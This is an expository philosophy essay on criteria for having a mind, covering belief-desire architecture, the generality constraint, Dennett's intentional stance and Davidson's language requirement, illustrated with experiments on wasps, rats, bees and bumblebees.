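# Minimal and maximal criteria for having a mind: compositional belief, the generality constraint and inferential promiscuity

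## What it means to ask whether something has a mind

Philosophers who ask what it takes to have a mind are looking for a criterion that separates things with minds from things without them. The proposed criteria range from minimal to maximal. A minimal criterion is one that simple creatures could meet, typically a working system of perception, belief, desire and action choice. A maximal criterion takes adult human thought as its model and requires language, a grasp of reasons or reflection on one's own beliefs. Three intermediate tests are common: whether beliefs consist of reusable parts, whether those parts recombine freely, and whether a belief can combine with almost any other belief in inference.

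Two cases show how far apart criteria for having a mind can be. A honeybee in a dark hive can follow another bee's dance and then fly to a patch of flowers it has never visited, though it has no words for what it does. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can correctly explain that the angle of the dance from the vertical gives the direction of the food relative to the sun and that the number of waggles gives the distance, though it has never had to find food itself. Someone with a minimal criterion will think the bee is the better candidate for having a mind, someone who cares most about language will favor the model, and many people would hesitate over both.

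### Some vocabulary

A representation is a state that stands for something and can be wrong about it. A pencil cross on a map represents a well as being at a certain spot, and if the well is somewhere else, the cross is wrong. The content of a representation is what it represents, in this case that there is a well at that spot.

A belief is a state that represents the world as being some way and, together with desires, guides action. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define it as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. They apply the term to mundane matters as well as convictions, from Trenton's being the capital of New Jersey to God's existence. People can believe something without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people believe they have heads, and that they can hold only a few of their beliefs at the front of the mind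 at any one time.

A desire sets a goal and, together with beliefs, moves the one who has it to act. A desire can have the same content as a belief. For example, one person may believe that there is beer in the fridge while another just wants there to be. If the fridge is empty, only the first person is mistaken, since the second just didn't get what they wanted.

A concept is an ability to think of a thing or a property, and it can be reused in many different thoughts. People have long disagreed about how much reuse this requires. George Romanes, a Victorian naturalist, credited dogs with a general idea of "good-for-eating" that they could have apart from any particular food. His contemporary C. Lloyd Morgan replied that all the relevant behaviour could be explained if a dog merely recognized particular objects as good to eat, and that he knew of no independent evidence that a dog could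 separate the quality from the food. *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* (Curry 2023) retells the exchange. Some philosophers still side with Morgan in requiring stimulus-independence, the ability to think a thought when nothing present triggers it. Quilty-Dunn rejects this requirement. He holds that concepts are simply representations of a certain sort, and that a creature may have them before it can use them in inference.

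### Four questions that sound like one

Someone who wonders whether a bee or a language model "really thinks" may be asking whether it has a mind at all, has beliefs, has concepts, or understands what it is doing. These questions can have different answers.

Carruthers, in *On Being Simple Minded*, deliberately treats having a mind and having beliefs as the same question. On his account, to have a mind is to have a belief-desire architecture, in which perception informs beliefs, and beliefs and desires together select actions because of what they represent. But he notes that people ordinarily distinguish the two. They readily say that a fish sees the net sweeping towards it, since it swims so deftly out of the way, but many balk at saying that it has thoughts about its own impending capture. If seeing already counts as mental, the fish has some sort of mind, but this doesn't show that it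 has beliefs. Consciousness is a further question. Carruthers argues that bees have beliefs and desires but, in other work, denies that they are conscious. He also says, in *Invertebrate Minds*, that mindedness comes in degrees and in several kinds, so whether something has a mind may not have a simple yes-or-no answer.

We can sometimes tell what an animal believes without knowing what concepts it has. Most people would say that an ape fishing for termites in a mound believes there are termites in it and wants to eat them. But she may not distinguish termites from ants while classing both as insects, or think of termites as living things that reproduce. If she doesn't, the concept "termite" seems to be ours rather than hers. Carruthers proposes describing her belief from the outside, by saying that she believes, of the termites in that mound, that they are there. This description can be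 true even if we don't know how she thinks about termites.

A kingfisher's dive allows for the bending of light at the water's surface, so it accords with Snell's law, the formula for that bending. It doesn't follow that the bird understands optics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* uses this example to explain a distinction in Descartes, who granted that animals act in accordance with general rules but denied that they act *for* those reasons, because they showed no sign of transferring the rules to an open-ended range of new circumstances. A language model, unlike the kingfisher, may state Snell's law correctly and apply it to a textbook exercise, but one can still ask whether it understands anything.

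### Conditions and evidence

Much confusion about tests for minds comes from not saying whether a test is meant as a necessary condition, a sufficient condition or evidence. A necessary condition is one that anything with a mind must meet. A sufficient condition guarantees that whatever meets it has a mind, while evidence only makes a mind more or less likely.

Philosophers have treated speech as sufficient for thought, as necessary for it, and as evidence of it. Descartes called speech "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body", and took genuine declarative speech to be sufficient for thought. He did not think it was necessary, since he allowed that infants think before they can talk. But he did treat animals' lack of speech as evidence that they don't think. He argued that they have the organs for speech, or could invent signs as deaf people do, yet never grow into speech as infants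 do, and that the best explanation is that they have no thoughts to express. Three centuries later, the American philosopher Donald Davidson held that language is strictly necessary for belief. A parrot or a language model that produces sentences might meet Davidson's condition, but that would not show that it has beliefs, whereas for Descartes real speech would be enough to establish thought.

What a test result shows depends on whether the test is for a necessary condition, tests for a sufficient one, or supplies evidence. Failing a necessary condition for belief shows that a creature has no beliefs, and passing a sufficient condition shows that it has them. Passing a necessary condition or failing a sufficient one leaves the question open. When a test supplies evidence, the strength of a pass depends on how likely a thing with beliefs would be to pass, divided by how likely a thing without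 them would be to pass. A high pass rate among things with beliefs is therefore weak evidence if things without them pass just as often.

David Hume thought it "incontestable" that animals reason, because they behave so much as we do when we reason. Critics have objected that toy robotic dogs also behave somewhat as we do, yet few people infer that they have vivid ideas. Conversation has the same problem as a test of whether language models have minds. The models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so we would expect them to talk fluently about beliefs whether or not they have any. This makes their talk weaker evidence of beliefs, but it doesn't show that they have none.

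Gareth Evans's generality constraint, roughly the principle that a thinker's concepts must be free to recombine, can likewise be used in different ways. If we treat it as a necessary condition for having concepts, one missing combination is enough to raise doubts about whether a bee has them. If we instead treat recombination as evidence that a thinker's internal states are built from parts, we then need to ask what else could have caused it.

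### What makes it true that something believes?

Even if philosophers agreed on how a bee behaves, they would still disagree about what further fact, if any, would make it true that the bee believes there is nectar to the north.

Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One is to work from its physics. With an alarm clock, it is easier to ignore the springs or chips and assume that it will ring when set, because someone designed it to. With people, one usually takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance. This means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, claims that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts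 reliably and extensively.

Dennett counts a thing as a believer if its behaviour can be reliably predicted by attributing beliefs and desires to it, a strategy he calls the intentional stance. This looks far too generous, because we could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, so the strategy adds no predictive power. He has more trouble with an objection of Robert Nozick's, which asks whether we would fail to be believers from the point of view of Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the particles up, as an engineer predicts a thermostat. Dennett says that the Martians would miss an objective pattern, one that can be seen only by taking the intentional stance. For example, a stockbroker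 can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements and sounds, all with much the same effect on the market, and an observer who tracks only particles does not see what those movements have in common.

Dennett's account counts even a thermostat as a believer, though only as a minimal case. One might credit it with half a dozen beliefs about a room and a boiler, but the same device could just as well regulate the water in a tank. If it had more ways of detecting cold and responding to it, fewer such reinterpretations would fit. Dennett therefore expects a system with rich beliefs to have a complex internal structure, although he does not think belief consists in that structure.

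In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Eric Schwitzgebel identifies believing with having a suitable pattern of dispositions. His stock example, which he repeats in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief is disposed to go to the fridge when they want a beer, to feel surprise if they find none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. The account differs from the old behaviourism because it includes dispositions to have experiences and draw inferences. A person can also fit the pattern partly. For example, a mother says that her son does not smoke marijuana, yet she grows suspicious when he comes home late and red-eyed, and is apt to tell her therapist that she is worried. Schwitzgebel says that she sort of believes her son does not smoke, and that once we have described all her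 dispositions, there is nothing left to discover about whether she believes it.

Realists about inner states think there is. Carruthers argues that being *interpretable* as a believer is too weak a criterion, since one can take Dennett's stance towards even the most rigidly programmed behaviour. He requires separate belief states and desire states, each with an internal structure that matches its content, that cause action in virtue of that structure. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a similar picture of human belief and offer experimental evidence for it. People who sort a pack of cards by pulling out "spades and clubs" are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pull out "non-diamonds and non-hearts", although the two piles are identical. They argue that the difference lies in how people represent the task, and that a bare disposition to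 make that pile does not explain it. On this view, the mother could have stored two conflicting beliefs in separate compartments, with her speech drawing on one and her suspicion on the other.

Schwitzgebel doubts that beliefs are stored representations. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than 127, and he asks whether she has stored each of these beliefs separately. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, accuses his opponents of mistaking a cartoon sketch of the mind for its architecture. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could settle whether such beliefs are stored. Other things being equal, people should affirm a stored belief faster than one they have to infer, so reaction times could distinguish the two. The comparison needs care, because recalling a long-unused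 password can take longer than making an easy inference. Curry thinks the sides have reached a stalemate because "belief" names two things: the attitudes that people ascribe to one another in daily life and the inner states that some cognitive scientists posit. If so, an animal could have beliefs in one sense but not the other.

What a test can prove depends on which of these views one holds. Suppose two programs answer every question about bees equally well, but one combines stored facts as needed and the other looks up each reply in an astronomically long list. If the intentional stance works equally well for both, then on Dennett's view they are equally believers, and a wide enough range of behavioural tests measures belief itself. For Schwitzgebel, the answers cover only part of the profile, which also includes dispositions such as feeling surprised, and a program that matched only part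 of it would count only partly as a believer. A realist will say that the programs may well differ and that no number of correct answers could settle the question. On this view behaviour is only evidence, to be considered alongside timing, patterns of error and whatever one can learn from the program's internal workings. Carruthers therefore has to show that stored information and goals drive the bee's flight, rather than a bundle of separate routines, while Dennett has to show only that the intentional stance predicts it.

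The criteria below run roughly from least to most demanding. Carruthers builds compositional structure into his minimal mind, but it has its own row because Dennett and Schwitzgebel do not require it for belief. The order of the last three rows is arbitrary, because Davidson requires language, John McDowell requires sensitivity to reasons and John Searle requires consciousness, and none of these is plainly the hardest to meet. Stephen Stich's criterion, inferential promiscuity, separates beliefs from other states that carry information.

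| Criterion | What a thing needs | Who proposes it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Behaviour that the intentional stance predicts reliably | Dennett, for belief |
| Belief-desire architecture | Perception that informs beliefs; beliefs and desires that select actions because of what they represent | Carruthers, for having a mind |
| Compositional structure | Beliefs made of parts whose meanings and arrangement fix the meaning of the whole | Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, for belief |
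| Generality constraint | If it can think that a is F, the ability to think that a is G, for every G it has a concept of | Evans, for concepts |
| Inferential promiscuity | Beliefs ready to combine with almost any other belief to yield new conclusions | Stich, for belief |
| Language | The ability to speak and to interpret the speech of others | Davidson, for belief |
| Grasp of reasons | An appreciation of why a reason counts for a belief or an action | McDowell, for belief and intentional action |
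| Consciousness | Conscious beliefs and conscious desires | Searle, for belief and desire |

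## The minimal answer: perception, belief, desire and choice of action

Carruthers argued in 2004 that ants and bees have minds, though he granted that few philosophers had gone so far. His criterion concerns how behaviour comes about, so two animals could behave in much the same way even if only one of them had a mind.

For example, a hungry bird may remember hiding seeds under an oak. On this account, its senses have given it a belief about where the seeds are, and its bodily state has given it a desire for food. Practical reasoning combines the belief and the desire and selects an action schema, a ready-made pattern of movement such as flying in a given direction. If the bird had wanted water and remembered a pond, the same process would have sent it to the pond.

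In a simpler arrangement, without beliefs or desires, perception and the state of the body act directly on the action schemata. When a butterfly lands on a leaf to lay her eggs, her pregnancy helps to set off the routine and the sight of the leaf guides the landing. Carruthers thinks this arrangement also explains many innate behaviours of mammals and birds, but that a creature with nothing more would have no mind, even if its behaviour were skilful.

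Carruthers is a realist about inner states, so the bird's belief and desire must be separate states, each with its own effects. Each must also be structured, so that a belief about seeds and an oak has one part for the seeds and another for the oak. This structure must affect what the bird does. For example, the bird might set off because its belief and desire both contain the part for seeds. Dennett thinks that only the inner speech of language users supplies states like these, so Carruthers needs to find an animal without language that has them.

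### Wasps, crickets and habits

A female Sphex wasp leaves a paralysed cricket in her burrow as food for her young. She drags the cricket to the entrance, leaves it there and goes in alone, apparently to check for intruders. If an experimenter moves the cricket back a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. The experimenter can make her repeat this indefinitely. A wasp that wanted a safe burrow and remembered having just checked it would not need to check again.

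Carruthers concludes that the Australian digger wasp has a series of building routines, each with a simple rule for when to stop, and no conception of what they are for. She builds a tower three times the length of her own body over her burrow and hangs a bell from it, which keeps out a smaller parasitic wasp. If someone gradually buries the tower while she works, she goes on building, which might suggest that she has the finished height in mind. But once she has started on the bell, she doesn't notice if the tower disappears under the soil, and the bell ends up half on the ground, where it is useless. If someone drills a small hole in the neck of the tower, she builds a second tower and bell on top of the hole.

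Flexible behaviour is not enough either. A male cricket's song attracts females, but also predators and parasitic flies that drop their eggs on him. Many males therefore wait silently near a singer and try to intercept the females. A silent male may begin to sing if a singer disappears, so he must register how many rivals are singing, and perhaps his own size and condition. Carruthers accepts that this is something like a decision, but says that triggering an innate routine, however complex the trigger, doesn't amount to acting on beliefs and desires. Probably the best reason not to call the cricket's information about his rivals a belief is that it only switches him between singing and silence, whereas the bird's memory of the oak could guide anything it did that required going there.

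Learned habits, like innate routines, are not enough for a mind. If rewards have merely strengthened a rat's tendency to press a lever when it sees one, the sight of the lever triggers the pressing, and the rat needs no belief about food. A creature with a mind can also have habits and reflexes. People sneeze by reflex, and Carruthers allows that an insect might follow fixed routines much of the time and act on beliefs and desires the rest of the time.

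### What rats know about levers

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues developed experiments that can distinguish a habit from an action aimed at a goal, for example by changing the value of the reward. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which rats learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then gave them an aversion to the reward by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those that had not trained much beyond learning the task pressed it less than before.

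Because the lever delivered nothing, the rats could not learn on the spot that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned on separate occasions: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is bad.

A design with two actions tests whether the rats simply felt less like doing anything. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which the animal presses a lever for food pellets and pulls a chain for sucrose solution, and the experimenter then lets it eat or drink its fill of one of them. Carruthers reports that when an emetic had put rats off one of two foods, they stopped performing the action that had produced that food, but not the other action.

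But they did so only if they had encountered the food again since being ill. Similarly, rats press no harder for a food when hungry than when nearly full, unless they have previously eaten that food while hungry. Dickinson infers that rats have two levels of motivation. Biological drives determine how rewarding an experience is at the time, and the rat has to learn from such experiences which foods to treat as goals.

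Another method weakens the causal link between the action and the reward. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then delivers the same food whether or not the rat presses, and the rat presses less. If pressing were purely a habit, food that happened to follow a press should still strengthen the habit. The drop suggests that the rat tracks how much its pressing affects whether it gets food.

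Rats even make the same mistakes about causes as people do. Dickinson and his colleagues had people press a space bar while a figure sometimes appeared on a screen, and had rats press a lever while food sometimes arrived. In both cases the outcome was equally likely with or without a press. When a signal such as a sound accompanied the outcomes that came without a press, both people and rats kept acting as if pressing worked. Presumably the signal seemed to explain those outcomes, so they attributed the others to pressing.

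*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains that actions can turn into habits with enough practice, after which the animal performs them without the goal in mind. Researchers still use the devaluation test to tell the two apart. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, a 2026 study, mice with limited training pressed a lever to earn one flavour of liquid food. They pressed less after 45 minutes of access to that flavour than after access to another flavour.

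Failing the devaluation test is harder to interpret than passing it. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were sensitive to devaluation after 16 training sessions and insensitive after 31, as expected if they had formed a habit. But rats with only two or eight sessions were also insensitive, and they are unlikely to have formed a habit so soon. An animal that keeps pressing a lever for a devalued food may be acting out of habit, or it may not yet have learned what the lever does.

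### Does a means have to be a cause?

Dickinson concludes from the rat experiments that rats have beliefs and desires. He and his colleague Cecilia Heyes also conclude that *only* creatures with the abilities these rats showed have beliefs and desires, so an animal with a mind must represent the causal link between its actions and their outcomes. They argue that any other behaviour must be either an innate routine or a conditioned habit. If they are right, insects will have great trouble meeting this standard.

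Carruthers replies that much learning is neither innate nor conditioned. A Tunisian desert ant tracks its position by dead reckoning, or path integration. Each time it turns, it combines the direction it has been walking in with an estimate of the distance to update its record of where it is relative to its starting point. The ant needs no reward to learn this. Ducks on a pond are another example. When two people throw food at rates of one to two, the flock divides itself in the same ratio within a minute, before many of the ducks have eaten anything and when very few have had food from both people.

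Carruthers then argues that a means can be a place to go as well as a cause to set in motion. The bird with the hidden seeds doesn't have to think that flying in a certain direction will cause it to be at the oak. It only has to match the landmarks it sees with what it remembers and then fly that way. Similarly, people who remember a beer in the fridge set off for the kitchen without first considering that walking will cause them to have the beer. Carruthers also sees no reason why a desire should have to be learned. He thinks rats need to learn the value of foods and the effects of their actions because they are generalists that eat and try many different things, and that a creature with a narrower life could manage with a simpler mind.

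Dickinson's standard has the advantage of a laboratory test, but the test has spatial counterparts. In one experiment, rats found food in both a small dark room and a large white room of a maze. The next day, somewhere else, they received food in a large white room and shocks in a small dark one. Back in the maze the day after, they went straight to the white room. Like Adams's rats, they combined what they knew about where things were with something they had learned later and elsewhere. However, if they could see both rooms from the start, a fear of dark rooms could explain the result. Western scrub jays are a clearer case. Once they have learned that one kind of food rots faster than another, they go first to the places where they hid the faster-rotting kind. A goal and a memory seem to combine to produce this action, and it's hard to see why it should count for less because the memory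 is of a place.

### One belief, two journeys

The case for bees rests on their apparently using one piece of information for different purposes. Carruthers sets out two practical inferences.

| | Flying out | Flying home |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the food | Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive | Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive |
| Belief about the bee's position | Here is the hive | Here is the nectar |
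| Desire | Nectar | Hive |
| Movement | 200 metres north | 200 metres south |

The belief about the food is the same in both columns, but it contributes to opposite movements depending on where the bee is and what it wants. A fixed link between that belief and one direction of flight couldn't produce both movements. The bee's action must depend on how the parts of its beliefs and desires fit together, which is what it means to require that their structure be causally effective.

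Carruthers also states the general rule behind the table. If a bee is at x, believes that F lies m metres from x in a certain direction, and wants F, it moves m metres in that direction. This rule applies directly to the outward flight. For the homeward flight, the bee must first reverse the vector, converting its belief that the nectar is 200 metres north of the hive into the belief that the hive is 200 metres south of the nectar.

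This argument has a gap, because a bee that has just flown out by path integration already has a running record of the way home and needn't consult its belief about the nectar. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (Patel, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) narrows the gap by showing that bumblebees foraging on foot could move several vectors from path integration into long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place to walk home. But a stored vector that leads home may be separate from the one that leads out, so the experiment doesn't show that bees get home by reversing the direction in the belief that led them out.

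Another doubt is whether the belief is about nectar. The dance gives only direction and distance, and the watching bee learns what the food is by tasting what the dancer has brought. Perhaps the taste of nectar switches on a routine for flying wherever the dance points, in which case the bee needs no state that represents *nectar* as being anywhere. Carruthers answers that bees weigh the quality of the food against its distance. They don't dance for even a rich source if it is too far away, and bees watching a dance ignore rich food that is too distant. Dancers are also more reluctant when the food is dilute, evening is near or a storm is coming. This is good evidence that the bee combines distance and quality before deciding, though it could combine them in a single running score of whether the trip is worthwhile, without keeping either as a separate part.

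### Could separate modules do it?

A sceptic can propose that the bee has only a collection of modules, each leading from perception to one kind of behaviour, and no central store of beliefs. Carruthers counts at least five modules that it would need: one for scouting, one for returning to the hive, one for deciding whether to dance and then dancing, one for going back to a known food source, and one for following another bee's dance to food. Each would have to work out directions and distances separately. He finds it wildly implausible that such a small brain would duplicate the same computation in five modules, and far more plausible that the bee can combine any current goal with any stored direction, which could produce flights it has never made before.

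The argument from resource demands is weaker than it was in 2004, because a module that only finds the way home can evidently need very few resources. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (2026) describes a robot that makes a short flight around its starting point and trains a small neural network to convert camera images directly into a direction and distance home. The training is a quick form of associative learning and needs only a few images.

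The robot's design also suggests a compromise that Carruthers doesn't consider. Its network learns from path integration, which other modules could also use. A bee might likewise have one navigation system that supplies several separate routines, which would avoid the duplication without a general system of beliefs and desires. To rule this out, one would have to show that bees can use old information for a goal it has never served before.

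Calvo Garzón (2008), in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, asks whether a criterion for having a mind that bees meet can exclude plants. Some plants turn their leaves during the night to face the coming sunrise, and go on doing so for up to four days without having followed the sun. Bees can estimate where the sun is when they can't see it. He asks why, if the bee's internal stand-in for the sun helps to give it a mind, the leaf's doesn't do the same for the plant. He offers this as a step towards reducing the criterion to absurdity, for readers who find it absurd that plants could have minds.

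Calvo Garzón can extend the argument to plants only because he first relaxes the demand for structure. He replaces discrete beliefs made of reusable parts with information spread across a whole network, arguing that there is no principled reason to prefer discrete beliefs as a general model of how minds work. Even with this change, the leaf seems closer to the cricket than to the bird, because it uses its information only to turn. But Calvo Garzón is right that Carruthers never says what makes an internal state a representation.

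### Do bees have maps?

Carruthers wrote during a dispute about how bees navigate, which biologists have still not settled. One view is that a bee has a mental map, which would let it work out the relative positions of any two places on it. The other is that it has separate vectors and memories of what particular places look like.

The biologist James Gould reported in 1986 that he had carried bees from the hive in a dark box and released them somewhere new, and that they flew directly to their usual feeding place if there was a prominent landmark nearby. Without one, they flew in the compass direction that would have led there from the hive. The 2026 meta-analysis *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* reports that several later teams could repeat his result only when landmarks at one site were visible from the other. The bees may simply have been heading for something they could see. The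 evidence for shortcuts in rats is no better. Only about 17% of the studies that used Edward Tolman's classic maze, including his own, found a significant preference for the shortcut.

Even a genuine shortcut wouldn't prove that an animal has a map. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* reports an experiment in which ants walked through channels that hid every familiar landmark and still took new direct routes between two feeding places they knew. They could rely only on path integration. If **a** leads from the nest to one feeding place and **b** to another, then **b** − **a** leads from the first to the second, and a creature that can do the equivalent of this subtraction needs no map to take the shortcut.

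The ant result helps Carruthers in one way. He had conceded that bees without maps would know only how each place lies from the hive, and would lack the ability to work out how those places lie from one another. At least one insect, it turns out, can get from one feeding place to another with vectors alone. (Whether an insect's concepts recombine as freely as Evans requires is a further matter.)

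The neurobiologist Randolf Menzel has long argued that honeybees have maps. In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023), he draws on radar tracking to propose that bees store aerial pictures of the landscape and link them into a network of places. He also argues that bees recall this memory when they follow a dance, and expect to see features they have learned. If so, bees use the same information for navigation and communication, and the module theory leaves out this sharing.

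The individual experiments are less decisive. In *Generalization of navigation memory in honeybees*, Bullinger, Greggers and Menzel (2023) took foragers from five home areas with different landmarks and tracked their search flights over a common test area. Two mathematical models showed that the bees were not searching purely at random. This is consistent with their using memories of home, but doesn't show what form the memories take. *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation* prefers a map as the explanation, but says that its experiments can't distinguish a map from a memory in which each familiar place has its own vector home.

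A 2026 drone study gives slight support to the view that bees navigate by routine. Andrew Straw's team at Freiburg recorded 255 flights between a hive and food about 120 metres away. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Track Bees in 3D and Discover Remarkable Secret Navigation Skills* reports that each bee kept to its own route, often to within a few centimetres, and strayed most over a cornfield, where there was little to see. Bees could fly this way using a map or just by following a remembered series of views.

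Carruthers says that stored vectors would be enough for his argument, so bees need not have maps. But they must be able to use their stored information for more than one goal. Straw's bees flew repeatedly between the same two places, so their precision isn't evidence either way about whether they can do this.

### Bumblebees and a ball

In June 2026 a Finnish team published an experiment in which bumblebees had to use a familiar object in a new way. It is an insect version of Wolfgang Köhler's test, in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana. Bhambore and colleagues (2026), in *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees*, taught bees that a blue "flower" on the floor held sugar water. The bees also learned to push aside a small foam ball when it covered the flower. The team then put the flower on the ceiling of an arena that was too low for the bees to fly in but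 slightly too high for them to reach the ceiling from the floor. They could get to the flower only by rolling the ball underneath it and climbing on top.

Prisco (2026), in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, reports that 75% of these bees succeeded, and that bees without experience of the ball failed. Olli Loukola, the senior author, thinks the earlier experience mattered because it stopped the bees fearing the ball. But the experienced bees had also received sugar for moving it. The bees that failed had neither encountered the ball nor been rewarded for moving it, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

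In NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps and elephants* (2026), Loukola raised the possibility that the bees were playing and got lucky, and said that bumblebees love rolling balls. The team therefore hid the flower behind a barrier, and 16 of 22 bees still got the ball to it, according to Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates*. In a last experiment, the bees saw a flower above one of two compartments, then had to roll the ball into one of them from a spot where they couldn't see the flower. Of 30 bees, 23 chose correctly, 16 of them without first trying the wrong side. If the bees were choosing at random, 23 or more would be correct only about three times in a thousand.

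So the bees remembered where the flower was and acted on the memory, in a task for which neither evolution nor training had given them a complete routine. The compromise between modules and beliefs seemed to rule out something close to this. It is less clear whether the bees understood what the ball was for. The last experiment ended as soon as the ball entered a compartment, so it tested whether they knew where to take the ball, not whether they meant to climb on it. A bee that had learned to connect balls, blue and sugar might push the ball towards the blue and discover only on arrival that it could use the ball as a step.

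Other experiments give reason for caution. In *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks indicate means-end comprehension?*, bumblebees could pull a string to get a reward, but they needed experience before they preferred a connected string to a broken one, and they then chose by matching what they saw to a remembered image. New Caledonian crows also showed no significant preference for the connected string when they couldn't see the effects of their pulling. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* describes a two-step puzzle box that bumblebees mastered only after watching trained demonstrators. Individual bees also differ, and McWaters, Kearsley and colleagues (2026) report in *Bumble bees that follow a stricter routine innovate less* that bees that keep more loosely to their usual foraging pattern have more success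 with flowers of an unfamiliar shape.

None of the ball experiments used Dickinson's devaluation test. To run it, researchers could train bees to find a different sugar solution in each of two flowers, let them drink their fill of one solution, and then see which flower they roll the ball towards. If the bees chose the flower whose sugar they still wanted, a fondness for rolling balls would no longer explain their behaviour.

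## The maximal answers: language, reasons and consciousness

Donald Davidson would have denied that a bumblebee rolling a ball towards a remembered flower believes anything. He accepted that creatures without language can tell colours and shapes apart, learn, generalise and get more food as a result, but he thought no amount of such success shows that they have beliefs.

Davidson also accepts that we explain what dogs and frogs do by crediting them with beliefs and desires, and that we have no practical alternative. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he compares this with an onlooker who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and says that one wants to destroy an aeroplane. The onlooker may be justified in saying this, having no better explanation, but is still wrong, because the desire belongs to the people who built the missile. Davidson grants that many animals behave in far more varied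 ways than missiles, so he needs a further argument that they lack something belief requires.

### Davidson's argument from error

The argument leads from belief to language:

1. To have beliefs, a creature must grasp that it could be mistaken.
2. To grasp that, it must have the concept of belief, the idea of a state that can be true or false.
3. To have the concept of belief, it must be able to interpret the speech of others.

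In *Externalisms*, a 1996 conference paper, Davidson uses the example of a fake cow to explain why a believer must grasp the possibility of error. A creature that treats cows and fake cows alike may simply have a disposition to respond to anything that looks like a cow. There is nothing wrong with a category that includes both, even if we might call the creature's response to the fake a mistake. But someone who *thinks* that the fake is a cow is mistaken by their own standard. Davidson concludes that having a concept involves understanding that one can misapply it.

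Critics reply that a state can be wrong even if its owner doesn't know that it can be. Carruthers, Searle and Michael Tye, whose objections the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects, agree that beliefs must be open to revision in light of evidence, but they hold that a creature can revise its beliefs without being aware of doing so. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), adds that a creature could hardly have beliefs about its beliefs unless it could already believe things. Davidson might answer that the two abilities arrive together, since he thinks that a creature can't have beliefs, desires or intentions without having all three. The critics still need to explain what makes an animal's response to the fake cow a mistake, but nothing so far shows that the explanation must mention the animal's own understanding.

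Davidson uses surprise to connect error with the concept of belief. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. A loud noise could startle him whatever he believed, but to be surprised about the coin, he thinks, he must notice a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now, and that is a belief about a belief.

Davidson applies this to a story by Donald Weiss about Arthur, a superdog from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone, without language. Arthur knows that metal softens in fire, but one day he finds a piece that doesn't. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up and builds a much bigger fire, which softens the metal. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and reflects on them. Since Arthur has no language, Davidson has to deny that he is surprised.

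Carruthers explains surprise without appealing to beliefs about beliefs. A mechanism in the head receives two contents, that there is a coin in the pocket and that there isn't, and detects the conflict. It then widens the eyes, raises alertness and directs attention to the pocket. Being surprised is being aware of these changes, and the mechanism never has to represent that the person *believed* there was a coin.

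Roskies makes a different objection to Davidson, based on experiments with infants. Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen and then visibly added a second toy. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations. If this is surprise, and surprise requires the concept of belief, then creatures without language have that concept. Roskies and Carruthers explain the infants' behavior differently, but Davidson can be right only if both explanations are wrong. He could say that the infants are only startled, but he would then need a way to tell startled infants from surprised ones without relying on whether they can talk.

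Couto (2022) argues that Davidson's later papers avoid these objections because they drop the appeal to surprise and rely on the difference between following a rule and merely conforming to one. Young vervet monkeys often give the wrong alarm call, and on one interpretation the adults correct them. For Davidson, correction by itself only improves a disposition. He compares toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow, since neither teaches anyone that the earlier behaviour was incorrect. But this leaves open how we could tell, without language, that a monkey had learned that its call was incorrect.

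### Two speakers and a shared object

Davidson supports the step from the concept of belief to language with an analogy from surveying. Someone bolted to the ground could tell the direction of many objects but not how far away they were. To locate an object, they would have to move and take a second line of sight, because the object is where the two lines cross. Davidson thinks we get the idea of an objective world from a triangle like this one, with two creatures and an object at its corners.

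In *The Second Person* (1992), Davidson asks why we say that a dog trained to salivate at a bell is responding to the bell, rather than to the vibration of the air near its ears or the activity in its nerves, either of which would make it salivate without any bell. If a second creature also responds to the bell, the two responses share the bell as a cause, whereas each creature has its own nerve endings. Davidson argues that without a second creature there would be no answer to what the first was responding to, even for someone who knew everything about the first creature.

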